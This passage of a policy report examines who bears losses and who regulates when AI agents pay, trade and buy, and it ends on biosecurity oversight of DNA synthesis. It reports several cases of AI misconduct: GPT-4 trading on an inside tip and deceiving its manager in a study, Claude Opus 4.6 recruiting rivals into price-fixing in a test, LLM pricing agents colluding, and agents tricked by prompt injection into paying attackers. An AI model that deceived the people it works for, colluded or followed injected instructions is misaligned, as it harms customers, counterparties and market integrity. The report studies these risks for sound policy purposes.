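| The agent overspends and the goods arrive as ordered | Dana bears $1,900, less anything she recovers by returning the goods or claiming against the agent's provider | Dana probably bears $1,900; if a dispute succeeds, the merchant does |
| A thief uses details stolen from the agent's provider | Dana bears $50, or up to $500 if she reports late; the bank bears the rest | Dana bears at most $50; the card issuer or the merchant bears the rest |
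| An attacker tricks the agent into paying him | Unclear: Dana bears $1,900 if the payment counts as her agent's, and $50 to $500 if it counts as the attacker's | Unclear for the same reason, with a $50 limit if the use was unauthorised |

### Whether software is a "person"

Both regulations define a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. Dana might therefore argue that she never gave her card to a "person", so the exception in Regulation E does not apply to her.

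The first half of the same definition is an obstacle to this argument, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If software cannot be a person, either Dana made the payment, using the agent as a tool, or the company that operates the agent made it, using access she gave it. She pays in both cases. State contract law also tends to treat software as a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no human reviewed their actions.

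Dana would have a better argument if she had not given the agent full access and her bank or card network had instead issued it a separate card number with a $200 limit. She could then say that she had furnished access to only $200, and that a $1,900 payment went through because somebody failed to enforce the limit. This argument would be new to a court, but it does not depend on deciding what software is.

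The law firm Goodwin calls the question of liability between customer and bank "largely settled". In its view, customers who give their credentials to a third party, human or AI, are liable for what it does with them unless the bank has been told that the permission has ended or has broken its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association wrote more cautiously that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. Goodwin advises financial technology companies and the association represents banks, so neither had much reason to look for readings of the law that favour the customer. According to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news article about the American banks, no regulator or court had ruled by late November 2026 on whether an AI agent counts as someone to whom the customer has given access.

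### The company behind the agent

According to Goodwin, the open dispute is between Dana and the agent's provider. No statute deals with it, so the courts would apply the general law of agency and contract, case by case. They would look at what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

Overspending a stated budget is an easy case because the instruction was clear. In Goodwin's harder example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. A human travel agent would have known not to book it, and the user could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable. A provider could avoid such disputes by asking the user to approve each purchase and its terms, but Goodwin points out that this would make the product less attractive.

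No regulator is specifically responsible for the provider. The FTC can act if a provider deceives or unfairly harms customers, and its July 2026 proposal would cover an agent that chose the more expensive laptop because the seller had secretly paid for the recommendation. The law against deception and unfair harm is harder to apply when an agent simply misreads an instruction. One clause of Regulation E could apply to providers directly. A company that issues its own card or code for reaching a customer's bank account, without an agreement with the bank, takes on most of a bank's duties under the regulation. A provider whose agent types in Dana's existing password has issued nothing, so the clause probably doesn't cover that arrangement, which is the riskiest. The CFPB interprets the regulation and could decide otherwise, although courts now owe its reading less deference than before *Loper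 Bright*.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a firm that starts payments from accounts customers hold elsewhere needs a licence as a payment initiation service provider. If a payment made through the firm is unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the firm if the firm was at fault. The United Kingdom kept this system after leaving the EU. These rules put the firm under a regulator and give the customer someone to claim from at once, but they don't settle whether an agent that overspends has made an unauthorised payment.

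### What the card networks add

Visa and Mastercard give cardholders more protection than the law requires. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the card networks charge customers nothing for unauthorised transactions, even where the law would allow $50 or more. They also provide extra rights to chargebacks, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the merchant's side. The fees that merchants pay to accept cards cover the expense. But the policy on unauthorised transactions does little for Dana, because her agent's purchase probably counts as authorised.

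The networks' new rules for agents therefore concentrate on proving what the customer allowed. According to Goodwin, Visa requires the provider of a payment agent to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard's Agent Pay programme centres on card numbers made for a particular agent. If such limits work, Dana's $1,900 payment would fail at the checkout and nobody would have to decide who bears the loss.

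Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, takes a similar approach with digitally signed records called mandates. One records what the user asked for, including limits such as price, and another records the basket the user approved. When the user is not present to approve the basket, the first record is the main evidence of what they wanted. The protocol can show that an agent broke its instructions, but it leaves the question of who should refund the customer to contracts and law.

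A provider that follows the network rules will probably avoid the network's penalties, but Goodwin warns that customers can still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority. Merchants are also at risk. A buyer who dislikes what the agent chose has a reason to claim the goods were not accepted or not delivered as agreed, and merchants with too many chargebacks can lose their card processing. Large merchants can shift some of this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power.

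These protections apply only on the card networks. Technology and cryptocurrency companies are building cheaper ways for agents to pay, some using stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar. The Consumer Bankers Association fears that agents will choose these methods to save money and customers will discover later that they have fewer protections. Banks would lose business if payments moved, so the association has an interest in giving this warning, but it is right that the protections are weaker.

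### Regulators who knew and waited

Liability was being discussed publicly well before the losses became public. On July 23, 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association held a webinar on liability and authorisation when agents pay. In September, *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), from the financial technology research institute FinRegLab, also raised the difficulty of gaining the benefits of agents while protecting their users. That autumn the association held a two-day symposium in Washington and named 39 of the organisations that took part, including the FTC, the OCC, the FDIC and the Conference of State Bank Supervisors. The list was incomplete and did not include the CFPB, which writes both regulations.

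In January 2026 the association reported that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents in consumer payments and had shown no intention of doing so soon. Its announcement, *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI*, stressed that the paper did not call for immediate new regulation. The association suggested that the industry write private network rules that would bind developers, merchants and banks.

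Agencies that sent staff to a symposium on the problem must know about it. Their silence also doesn't fit Buzbee's commons theory very neatly. Several bodies are responsible for parts of the problem, but the question that matters most to Dana is what Regulation E means, and the CFPB clearly leads on that. The association expected no federal action because the Trump administration had signalled that AI and agents should be allowed to flourish. Holding back for that reason is forbearance, which fits the bureau's withdrawal of older guidance in 2025. Commons theory fits the agent's provider better, because the FTC, the CFPB and the states each have partial responsibility there and none leads.

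The banking regulators also left agents out of their April 2026 guidance. In September, state attorneys general asked Congress to take the opposite approach, according to Pape (2026), *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, in the trade newspaper *American Banker*.

By October, bank executives were contacting the Federal Reserve about the rapid growth in customers' use of agents, and regulators privately welcomed the banks' first restrictions. Officials also thought the law might need clarifying on how customers authorise agents and who is liable for mistakes. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) relays this from the *Financial Times*, which cited unnamed sources. The Fed declined to comment. If the account is right, regulators preferred to let the banks act first.

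### The terms the banks wrote

In late October and November 2026, several of the largest American banks told customers in writing who would pay when an AI agent spent money wrongly. JPMorgan Chase changed the terms of its digital services on October 27. Colliander reports that under the new terms, third parties may not log in with a customer's details, and a customer who lets in an outside AI tool anyway takes on all the risks and losses, including those from things the agent was not supposed to do. On the same day, Bank of America warned its customers against giving their login details to agents.

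The *Terms of use* for JPMorgan Chase's website similarly make anyone who deploys an agent responsible for its errors, including "if it performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". The terms also require agents to identify themselves, label their traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether they are human.

Citi followed in the week of November 16. Its customers bear the loss even if the AI tool leaks their login details or someone hacks it, although the terms exclude Citi's own agents. PNC changed its terms that week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.

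Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on November 24, attracted the most attention. The May 2026 version of the bank's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already treated all actions by a customer's delegate as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", until the customer told the bank the delegate's authority had ended and the bank had a reasonable chance to act. This rule closely follows the exception in Regulation E. But the agreement defined delegates as persons, so it did not clearly cover software.

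The new Section 15 removed the doubt. It covers any software that acts for a person or business, even software that is not autonomous, and treats the software's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you", according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), which quotes the section at length. The bank does not monitor what agents do, and the customer remains responsible even if someone has manipulated the agent. The bank may also require customers to register their agents. Its own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), is milder and says only that requests "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

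Customers must also withdraw an agent's permission in time and keep evidence to show the bank on request. A Wells Fargo spokesperson told *American Banker* that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when it happens. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if an agent carried on and the customer could prove it had received an order to stop. Under Regulation E, the agent's transfers become unauthorised only after the customer notifies the bank, so telling the agent is not enough. Wells Fargo would be demanding more than the regulation requires if it refused a refund to a customer who had given notice but kept no proof of cancelling the agent.

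Section 15 applies only "subject to applicable law or regulation", and JPMorgan Chase's website terms also preserve the bank's obligations to clients under the law. These reservations matter a great deal for consumer accounts. In Dana's case, the terms change nothing about the debit purchase, because Regulation E already left the $1,900 with her. They can't take away her refund after a theft either, because no contract can raise her share of the loss above the legal limits. Citi's clause about hacked tools therefore looks weakest in cases of theft, even though it sounds harshest there. It has the best chance of holding up in cases of prompt injection, where the bank can argue that the agent made the payment. The terms matter more for business accounts, which Regulation E doesn't cover.

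Even an unenforceable term can deter customers from asking for a refund, because they may believe it. Those who do complain may not get a public ruling. The May version of Wells Fargo's agreement sent most disputes to binding arbitration, which is private, and waived class actions. The bank's summary of the November changes does not mention dropping either provision. Attorneys expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, but arbitration clauses will keep some of those cases out of court.

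Consumers have had little organised voice so far. An online petition, Civic Shout's *Tell Big Banks*, asks the banks to require a customer's explicit approval before an agent moves money, let customers revoke access immediately and set clear procedures for resolving losses. Goodwin, writing for the industry, also recommends approval for unusual or high-value payments and easy revocation. The disagreement is mostly over who pays when these precautions are missing or fail.

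### Security, cheap deposits and the banks' own assistants

The banks say they restricted agents for security reasons. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), citing an Axios investigation, reports that customers were giving agents their usernames and passwords, against the banks' terms. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* adds that some agents had tried to make transactions and that banks struggled to tell an agent from a human or an unauthorised bot. JPMorgan Chase told investors that it would block outside agents until it had tools to protect customers, citing the danger of thousands of "rogue agents". Bank of America wanted a person to approve money leaving an account, at least until banks and agent providers had worked out who was liable.

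The concern is reasonable. A shared password usually lets an agent do anything the customer can, with no spending limit, and a bank can't apply special rules to an agent it can't recognise.

Banks also stand to lose a lot of money if agents move customers' idle cash. The average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, while an agent could find accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. Albu reports that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo estimates that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on those balances would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. The estimate assumes that the banks would have to pay 3% on all of it, but many customers would never use an agent, and some of the money is there to pay bills and would stay put. Even a small part of that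 cost would give banks a strong reason to keep agents out. Banks themselves had told regulators about this risk. The economist also argued that widespread use of such agents could weaken the base of cheap deposits that banks use to fund loans, which would concern the wider financial system as well as shareholders.

Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, told *Wired* that banks were locking out external agents while building their own. Customers have used Wells Fargo's AI tool for more than a billion questions and answers, according to the magazine. Citi's exemption for its own agents gives them an advantage over outside ones.

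A bank would keep out agents that use stolen or borrowed passwords whether it was worried about security or protecting its deposits. Citi does not let agents carry out transactions on its platforms, though it still lets certain outside services read account information with the customer's permission. Once agents can identify themselves safely and customers can limit what the agents may do, a bank worried only about security should open transactions to well-identified agents, while one protecting its deposits would still refuse transfers to better-paying accounts elsewhere.

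Industry standards for AI agents' access to bank accounts are at an early stage. The Financial Data Exchange, which writes standards for sharing bank data with outside services, set up a task force on agents, made up of banks and technology firms. Its brief, FDX (2026), examines agents that use a customer's login on a bank's website and agents that connect through dedicated data channels.

The new terms arrived before agents were widely used. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told *Wired* that most people do not know what agents are, and she thought it reasonable for risk-averse banks to act early. The rule on who pays was therefore set before there was much evidence on how often agents overspend, or by how much.

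### Whose permission an agent needs

When a customer permits an agent to act but the bank refuses it, someone has to decide whose decision counts. American courts have begun to answer this question in a case about shopping. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a browser whose agent can buy things on Amazon from inside the user's account. Amazon alleged that Comet disguised its agent as a person browsing, and it relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user has the same permissions as the user.

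In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction barring Comet's agent from customers' password-protected accounts. She found strong evidence that the agent had entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. Within days the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold.

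An older Ninth Circuit decision favours site owners. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held that a company broke the anti-hacking law by continuing to use Facebook members' accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the members had consented. JPMorgan Chase's terms could support the same argument because they prohibit an agent from using the bank's systems after the bank has asked it not to. If courts agree, a bank could use the anti-hacking law against an agent's developer and its contract against the customer.

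The dispute is about access. If Amazon won, agents could reach accounts only on terms that the banks and retailers set. That would affect how often losses like Dana's $1,900 occur, but it would not decide who bears them.

### The states respond

State officials were the first to question the banks' terms in public. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), published on December 8, reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts. A day earlier, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) had described wider regulatory interest in the same terms. PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) explains that New York was examining who pays for an AI assistant's recommendation of a credit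 card or bank account. A paid recommendation could cost a customer money without any unauthorised payment.

California's inquiry began to attract notice more than 16 months after the bankers' webinar and six weeks after JPMorgan Chase's terms took effect. By then, private companies had written the first binding rules on agents, with card networks setting rules for agent providers and banks setting them for account holders.

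Rohit Chopra, who directed the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until early 2025, now heads California's Business and Consumer Services Agency. He has said that licensing rules still apply when companies use AI, and his agency is considering court action against companies that break state rules, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026).

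California has less power over these banks than over most companies because JPMorgan Chase, Citi, PNC, Citizens and Wells Fargo all operate as national banks, which the OCC supervises. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed states to sue national banks for breaking valid state laws but not to supervise them or demand their records by administrative subpoena. California could still sue under its unfair competition law, which lets the state treat a breach of federal law as a breach of its own, and ask a court to decide whether a bank's terms claim more than Regulation E allows. The CFPB could answer the same question without a lawsuit by publishing an interpretation of its own regulation.

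## Who watches AI agents that trade, and AI suppliers that many banks share?

An AI agent that buys shares comes under securities law, which the SEC enforces, and one that trades futures comes under the CFTC. Both agencies regulate mainly through the firms between customers and exchanges. Dana can trade her own money without registering, and the company that makes her agent has usually not registered either.

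Banks also buy general-purpose models from a few suppliers. When many agents or banks rely on one model, they can all make the same mistake on the same day, and no single customer or bank can foresee it.

### What a broker owes when the customer's agent trades

Securities law defines a broker as a person in the business of carrying out transactions for others, and an investment adviser as someone paid to advise others about securities. Both generally must register. Most brokers must also join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for its members under the SEC's supervision. For futures, the CFTC has its own categories of registered firms and advisers.

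Registered brokers must supervise their business, keep records and look for the best price reasonably available. If they recommend an investment, they must act in the customer's best interest. Under the Market Access Rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange must also have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders above set limits. In August 2012 faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million for inadequate controls, without having to show that anyone meant harm.

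On May 27, 2026, the retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts to trade shares (InvestmentNews, *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*, 2026). Robinhood's terms, published that day (2026), state that it does not supervise, monitor or audit these agents, and that "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". According to LexBlog's legal analysis *Agents at the Gate* (2026), similar wording makes the user responsible even for legal violations by the AI, but contract terms do not settle the regulatory questions.

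Securities law supports that caution, because it voids any contract term that waives compliance with the statute or its rules. If Dana's agent reads a false rumour and puts her $5,000 into a failing company, Robinhood probably owes her nothing, because it recommended neither the agent nor the shares and carried out the order correctly. If the agent instead sends thousands of duplicate orders, the registered firm that passes them to an exchange must have controls to stop them, and the terms cannot waive that duty.

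It is less clear how securities rules apply to the agent's developer. A company that charges a flat monthly fee for a general assistant does not look much like a broker, but an assistant that picks shares to suit Dana's finances is doing what an adviser does. In June 2026 seven House Democrats, including Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC when a developer would have to register and whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's duties. They noted that AI firms had so far operated largely outside securities regulation, and asked whether the SEC had studied the danger of agents trained on similar data trading in the same direction.

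### Rules that depend on intent or agreement

The laws against market manipulation apply to everyone, registered or not, but many of them depend on the trader's state of mind. Spoofing is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade against it. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld a futures trader's conviction partly because the programmer he had hired testified that he wanted software to place decoy orders. If an agent learns by trial and error that large, quickly cancelled orders move prices in its favour, prosecutors may have no such evidence of intent. Dana asked only for a good return, and the developer built a general assistant. A prosecutor could argue that one of them was reckless, which is enough for some offences but not for spoofing.

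Language models complicate this because they often write out their reasoning. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 run a simulated share portfolio for a struggling firm and gave it an inside tip about a merger. The model traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs, usually after noting that this was not allowed, and then gave its manager a false explanation. Written reasoning like this looks like evidence of intent, but the intent would be the software's, and the law has no way to prosecute software.

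Competition law treats buyers who agree to cap a price differently from buyers who reach the same price without agreeing. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that is told to find the lowest price and agrees with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. Suppose three bakeries each use an agent to buy flour that would cost $52 a bag if they competed, and all three end up paying at most $45. The mill loses at least $7 a bag whether or not the agents agreed on that limit.

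| How the bakeries' agents reach $45 | Likely position under US competition law |
|---|---|
| The agents exchange messages and settle on a cap | Probably an illegal agreement, if a court treats each agent's messages as its owner's |
| Each agent learns, without messages, that bidding above $45 starts a bidding war | Probably lawful, because nobody agreed to anything |
| All three bakeries use one supplier's software, which recommends $45 | Depends on whether the bakeries agreed to follow it and whether it pools their private data |

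Price-fixing by buyers is as illegal as price-fixing by sellers. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), the Supreme Court applied the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels, to refiners who had agreed on what to pay farmers for sugar beets. The bakeries would have trouble blaming their software for the messages, because American law already lets electronic agents form binding contracts. PYMNTS expects a second dispute, between the company and its AI supplier, over who should have prevented the deal.

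The second route has no obvious remedy. Courts have long allowed firms to watch and respond to each other's prices, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit cannot proceed on parallel behaviour alone. The FTC has a broader power over unfair methods of competition, but in 1984 an appeals court blocked its attempt to use that power against parallel pricing.

Most of the recent legal activity has concerned shared software. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing software. RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, agreed in November 2025 to settle a Justice Department case by limiting its use of landlords' private data. San Francisco had banned certain rent-setting software in 2024, and a California law in force since January 2026 restricts pricing algorithms that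 use competitors' data. Financial regulators played no part in these cases or laws.

### Evidence that agents collude

Experiments suggest the second route is more than theoretical. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs sell competing products in a simulated market. The programs saw past prices and their own profits and could not communicate. On a scale where 0% is the profit under normal competition and 100% is what a monopolist would earn, two sellers reached about 85%, three 64% and four 56%. When the researchers forced one of two programs to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish cheating, which is how human cartels hold together. But learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, far more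 than they would get in most real markets.

Language models are much quicker. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), GPT-4 agents set prices for rival sellers over 300 rounds. Their instructions did not mention collusion, yet prices settled above the competitive level, and small changes in wording affected how far above. Models that can write to each other may propose a deal directly. In a 2026 test by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business and recruited its competitors into price-fixing. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so the test shows what an agent may do under a careless instruction, not how often companies' agents collude.

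The experiment closest to financial trading is in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). In their simulated stock market, learning programs with private information traded less aggressively than they would have under competition, and so earned more. Some punished rivals whose trading moved prices too far. Others all became too cautious after early losses, which had the same effect without any strategy. Prices then reflected less of what the traders knew, which hurts everyone who relies on those prices.

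Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred from pricing patterns which German petrol stations had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This is consistent with learned collusion, though they had to estimate when stations adopted the software.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated a classic trading experiment with language models and found that they followed the crowd less than the human professionals had. That is reassuring about panics, but agents could still act alike because they share a model and read the same news.

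### What the market regulators have done

Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey warned about many firms relying on similar models in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020). In March 2021 the banking regulators and the CFPB asked the public how financial firms were using AI, but they did not propose a rule. Gensler became chairman of the SEC the next month, and in July 2023 the agency proposed a rule that would have made brokers and advisers eliminate conflicts of interest in predictive software that steers investors. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with 13 other proposals, under a new chairman, Paul Atkins. Foster and Sherman want the agency to revisit the issues, but the 2023 rule would not have covered the developer of Dana's agent, because it applied only to brokers and advisers.

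In a spring 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins has since called it a mistake to think that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime. He said that firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy and that the SEC will not dictate which models they use. That makes a broker responsible for an agent it runs itself, but Robinhood's position is that the customer deploys the agent. Speaking about crypto markets, where he plans to clarify who counts as a broker, Atkins also acknowledged that some new technology does not fit within one agency's jurisdiction. He warned that poor coordination could leave investors "unprotected in the gaps".

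FINRA has been more specific about the risks. *GenAI*, a section added to its annual oversight report in December 2025, lists agents that exceed their authority, act without human approval or pursue badly designed goals. It repeats that existing rules apply to member firms whatever technology they use. A month later, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert described member firms beginning to explore agents, including ones that devise and carry out trades, and stated that the article created no new requirements. FINRA's authority comes from membership, so it can ask brokers how they handle customers' agents but cannot question the agents' developers.

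The CFTC has talked about agents more than the SEC has. Its Innovation Advisory Committee discussed AI at its first meeting, on August 20, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026). Industry participants at a CFTC session that month suggested mathematically proving that trading code is correct, John Lothian News reported. Such a proof can show that software follows its specification, but a goal like "earn a good return" is too vague to be a useful specification. In September the CFTC announced a public forum on AI and agentic finance for October 28.

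At the forum the chairman, Michael Selig, described a household refrigerator that earns rewards on cryptocurrency and spends them on groceries. He asked whether its developer should register and how regulators would identify the customer behind its trades. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he saw a mismatch between such agents and the current rules, which assume that regulators can identify each participant and its role. He also warned that agents built on similar models might make correlated trades. Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. He had gone further on crypto, promising in August to propose market rules under the CFTC's existing powers if Congress did not pass a pending bill, according to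 Cooley.

For brokers, this is forbearance, because the SEC and FINRA already have the power to say what controls an account run by an agent needs. The developer's position is closer to Buzbee's regulatory commons, because the SEC, the CFTC, the FTC and the states each have an uncertain share of the authority. Probably no federal body has the power to stop agents that learn to collude without exchanging messages. Without a public rule, brokers have written their own terms for customers' trading agents, as Robinhood did in May 2026, almost three years after the SEC's proposal.

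### Deposits that move together

Agents can also endanger a bank without trading shares, by withdrawing deposits. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it the next morning. Most of those customers were companies that talked to the same investors.

A bank might have $10 billion in deposits, with AI agents managing $4 billion of it under instructions to avoid losses or find the best rate. If four models each handle a quarter of that $4 billion and one interprets a press release as bad news, $1 billion may leave within minutes. If one model handles all of it, $4 billion may leave. A software update or a better rate elsewhere could trigger the same withdrawals from a healthy bank.

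Federal law treats money that brokers place with banks as likely to be withdrawn quickly, and it restricts weaker banks from accepting it. The law regulates the banks, not the brokers. It also exempts agents whose main purpose isn't placing deposits, and a general AI assistant may well qualify. Banking regulators can require banks to hold more cash, but they have no power over the assistant's developer or the depositor.

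### Who can inspect a bank's AI supplier

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC examine services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. Banks must notify their regulator of such contracts, so the agencies could count how many banks use each supplier. Congress was thinking of work such as sorting cheques and bookkeeping, but the Act also covers "similar functions", and the agencies have long applied it to data processing. An AI developer could still argue that a general-purpose model is not a similar function, and after *Loper Bright* a court would decide that question without having to defer to the agencies.

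| US regulator | Can it examine a supplier directly? |
|---|---|
| OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC | Yes, for services to the banks they supervise |
| CFPB | Yes, for service providers to the firms it supervises, on consumer law |
| National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) | No; its temporary power expired at the end of 2001 |
| SEC, CFTC | Generally no; they examine the registered firm and what it knows about its supplier |

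The NCUA supervises credit unions, which are banks that their customers own. Congress gave it power over their suppliers in 1998 to prepare for the year 2000 computer problem, then let the power lapse. In 2015, GAO asked Congress to consider restoring it. GAO repeated the request in its May 2025 report on AI in financial services, noting that credit unions increasingly rely on outside companies for AI. The NCUA cannot fill this gap itself because it lacks the legal power.

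In 2022 the SEC proposed requiring investment advisers to check and monitor the companies they outsource to, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The three banking agencies can examine suppliers, but their April 2026 guidance on models left out generative and agentic AI. Even a thorough examination of one supplier for one group of banks would not show how much the whole financial system depends on it. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that the Treasury Secretary chairs, is responsible for assessing that dependence. It set up a working group on AI in December 2025. The council can put certain financial companies under Federal Reserve supervision, but an AI developer earns too little of its income from finance to qualify.

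In a 2024 survey of financial firms in Britain by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the three most-used cloud providers made up 73% of all the cloud providers that firms named, and the three most-used model providers made up 44% of the model providers. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that shared models could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify shocks. It also said that autonomous trading systems might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it.

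A 2023 statute already lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then make the supplier test its resilience and report incidents, and can restrict its services to financial firms. They cannot use these powers until the Treasury designates a supplier. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated anyone, and urged it to designate AI and cloud providers.

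The European Union has gone further. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which also took effect in January 2025, assigns each critical technology supplier to one of three European financial authorities as "lead overseer". In November 2025 the authorities named 19 such suppliers, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of them is mainly an AI developer, though banks often use AI developers' models through the big cloud companies.

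These regimes deal mostly with outages and cyberattacks. A model that stays online and gives thousands of banks the same bad answer would pass most of their tests. The regimes also don't protect a bank from losing a supplier for political reasons. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which does not supervise banks, issued an order to Anthropic under which any bank using the two Claude models would have had to cut off its foreign staff's access to them.

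## Who guards against AI being used to make biological weapons?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. It also controls exports of dangerous pathogens and some of their genes. The department shares the defence against biological weapons with the Departments of Health and Human Services, Agriculture and Homeland Security, the FBI and the agencies that fund research. Most of their powers predate chatbots and apply only when someone handles physical material.

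AI could help with a biological weapon at more than one stage. A model might give advice or design a gene. A company then makes the DNA, which most laboratories still order from a supplier, and somebody has to do the laboratory work. The table shows who has power over each step in the United States.

| Link | Who has power | What has to happen first | What nobody must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives advice or a design | Commerce's AI testing centre; Commerce's export officials; prosecutors | The developer agrees to a test; a foreign national gains access; a person intends or knows of a violent crime | Whether a model can give dangerous help, especially a model that specialises in biology |
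| A company makes the DNA | Research funders; Commerce; HHS and Agriculture | The buyer has federal research money; the DNA goes abroad; the sequence is on an official list | Orders within the country from buyers without federal money |
| A laboratory does the work | HHS and Agriculture; research funders; prosecutors | Someone holds a listed pathogen; the work has federal money; someone holds a pathogen without a peaceful purpose | Most privately funded work on pathogens that are not on the list |

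### Powers that depend on a pathogen, a shipment or a grant

HHS and the Department of Agriculture keep a list of pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, that they consider a severe threat. Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers one needs government authorisation, whoever pays for the work. The rules also cover some genetic material, such as DNA that can directly produce a listed virus, but not a chatbot's explanation or a design in a computer file.

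Criminal law also applies regardless of funding. Federal statutes prohibit possessing a biological agent without a peaceful justification, and a 2004 law punishes synthesising the smallpox virus without authorisation with 25 years to life in prison. Another statute makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while intending or knowing that they will use it in a violent crime. As with spoofing by trading agents, this offence requires a state of mind that software lacks and that the developer of a general assistant is unlikely to have.

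Agencies that fund research can set conditions on how laboratories work, but only for the people they fund. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The Commerce Department's export rules apply regardless of who funds the work, but only when listed material or technology leaves the United States or reaches a foreign national inside it.

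No federal law requires DNA companies to check what they are selling. But a company that supplies a regulated sequence to someone without authorisation may still be liable for the sale.

### Twenty years of voluntary checks

Concern about DNA made to order is much older than concern about AI. In 2002 scientists in New York State built poliovirus from synthetic material, and one of them called the work a warning about terrorism. A few companies soon began comparing orders with lists of dangerous pathogens. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended mandatory common standards for screening orders and a requirement that federally funded researchers buy only from companies that met them. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces what became of these ideas.

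A working group of federal agencies that began meeting in 2007 preferred voluntary guidance, which officials could update as the science changed and which needed no new regulatory system. HHS published the voluntary guidance in 2010. It was the first federal action aimed specifically at DNA orders.

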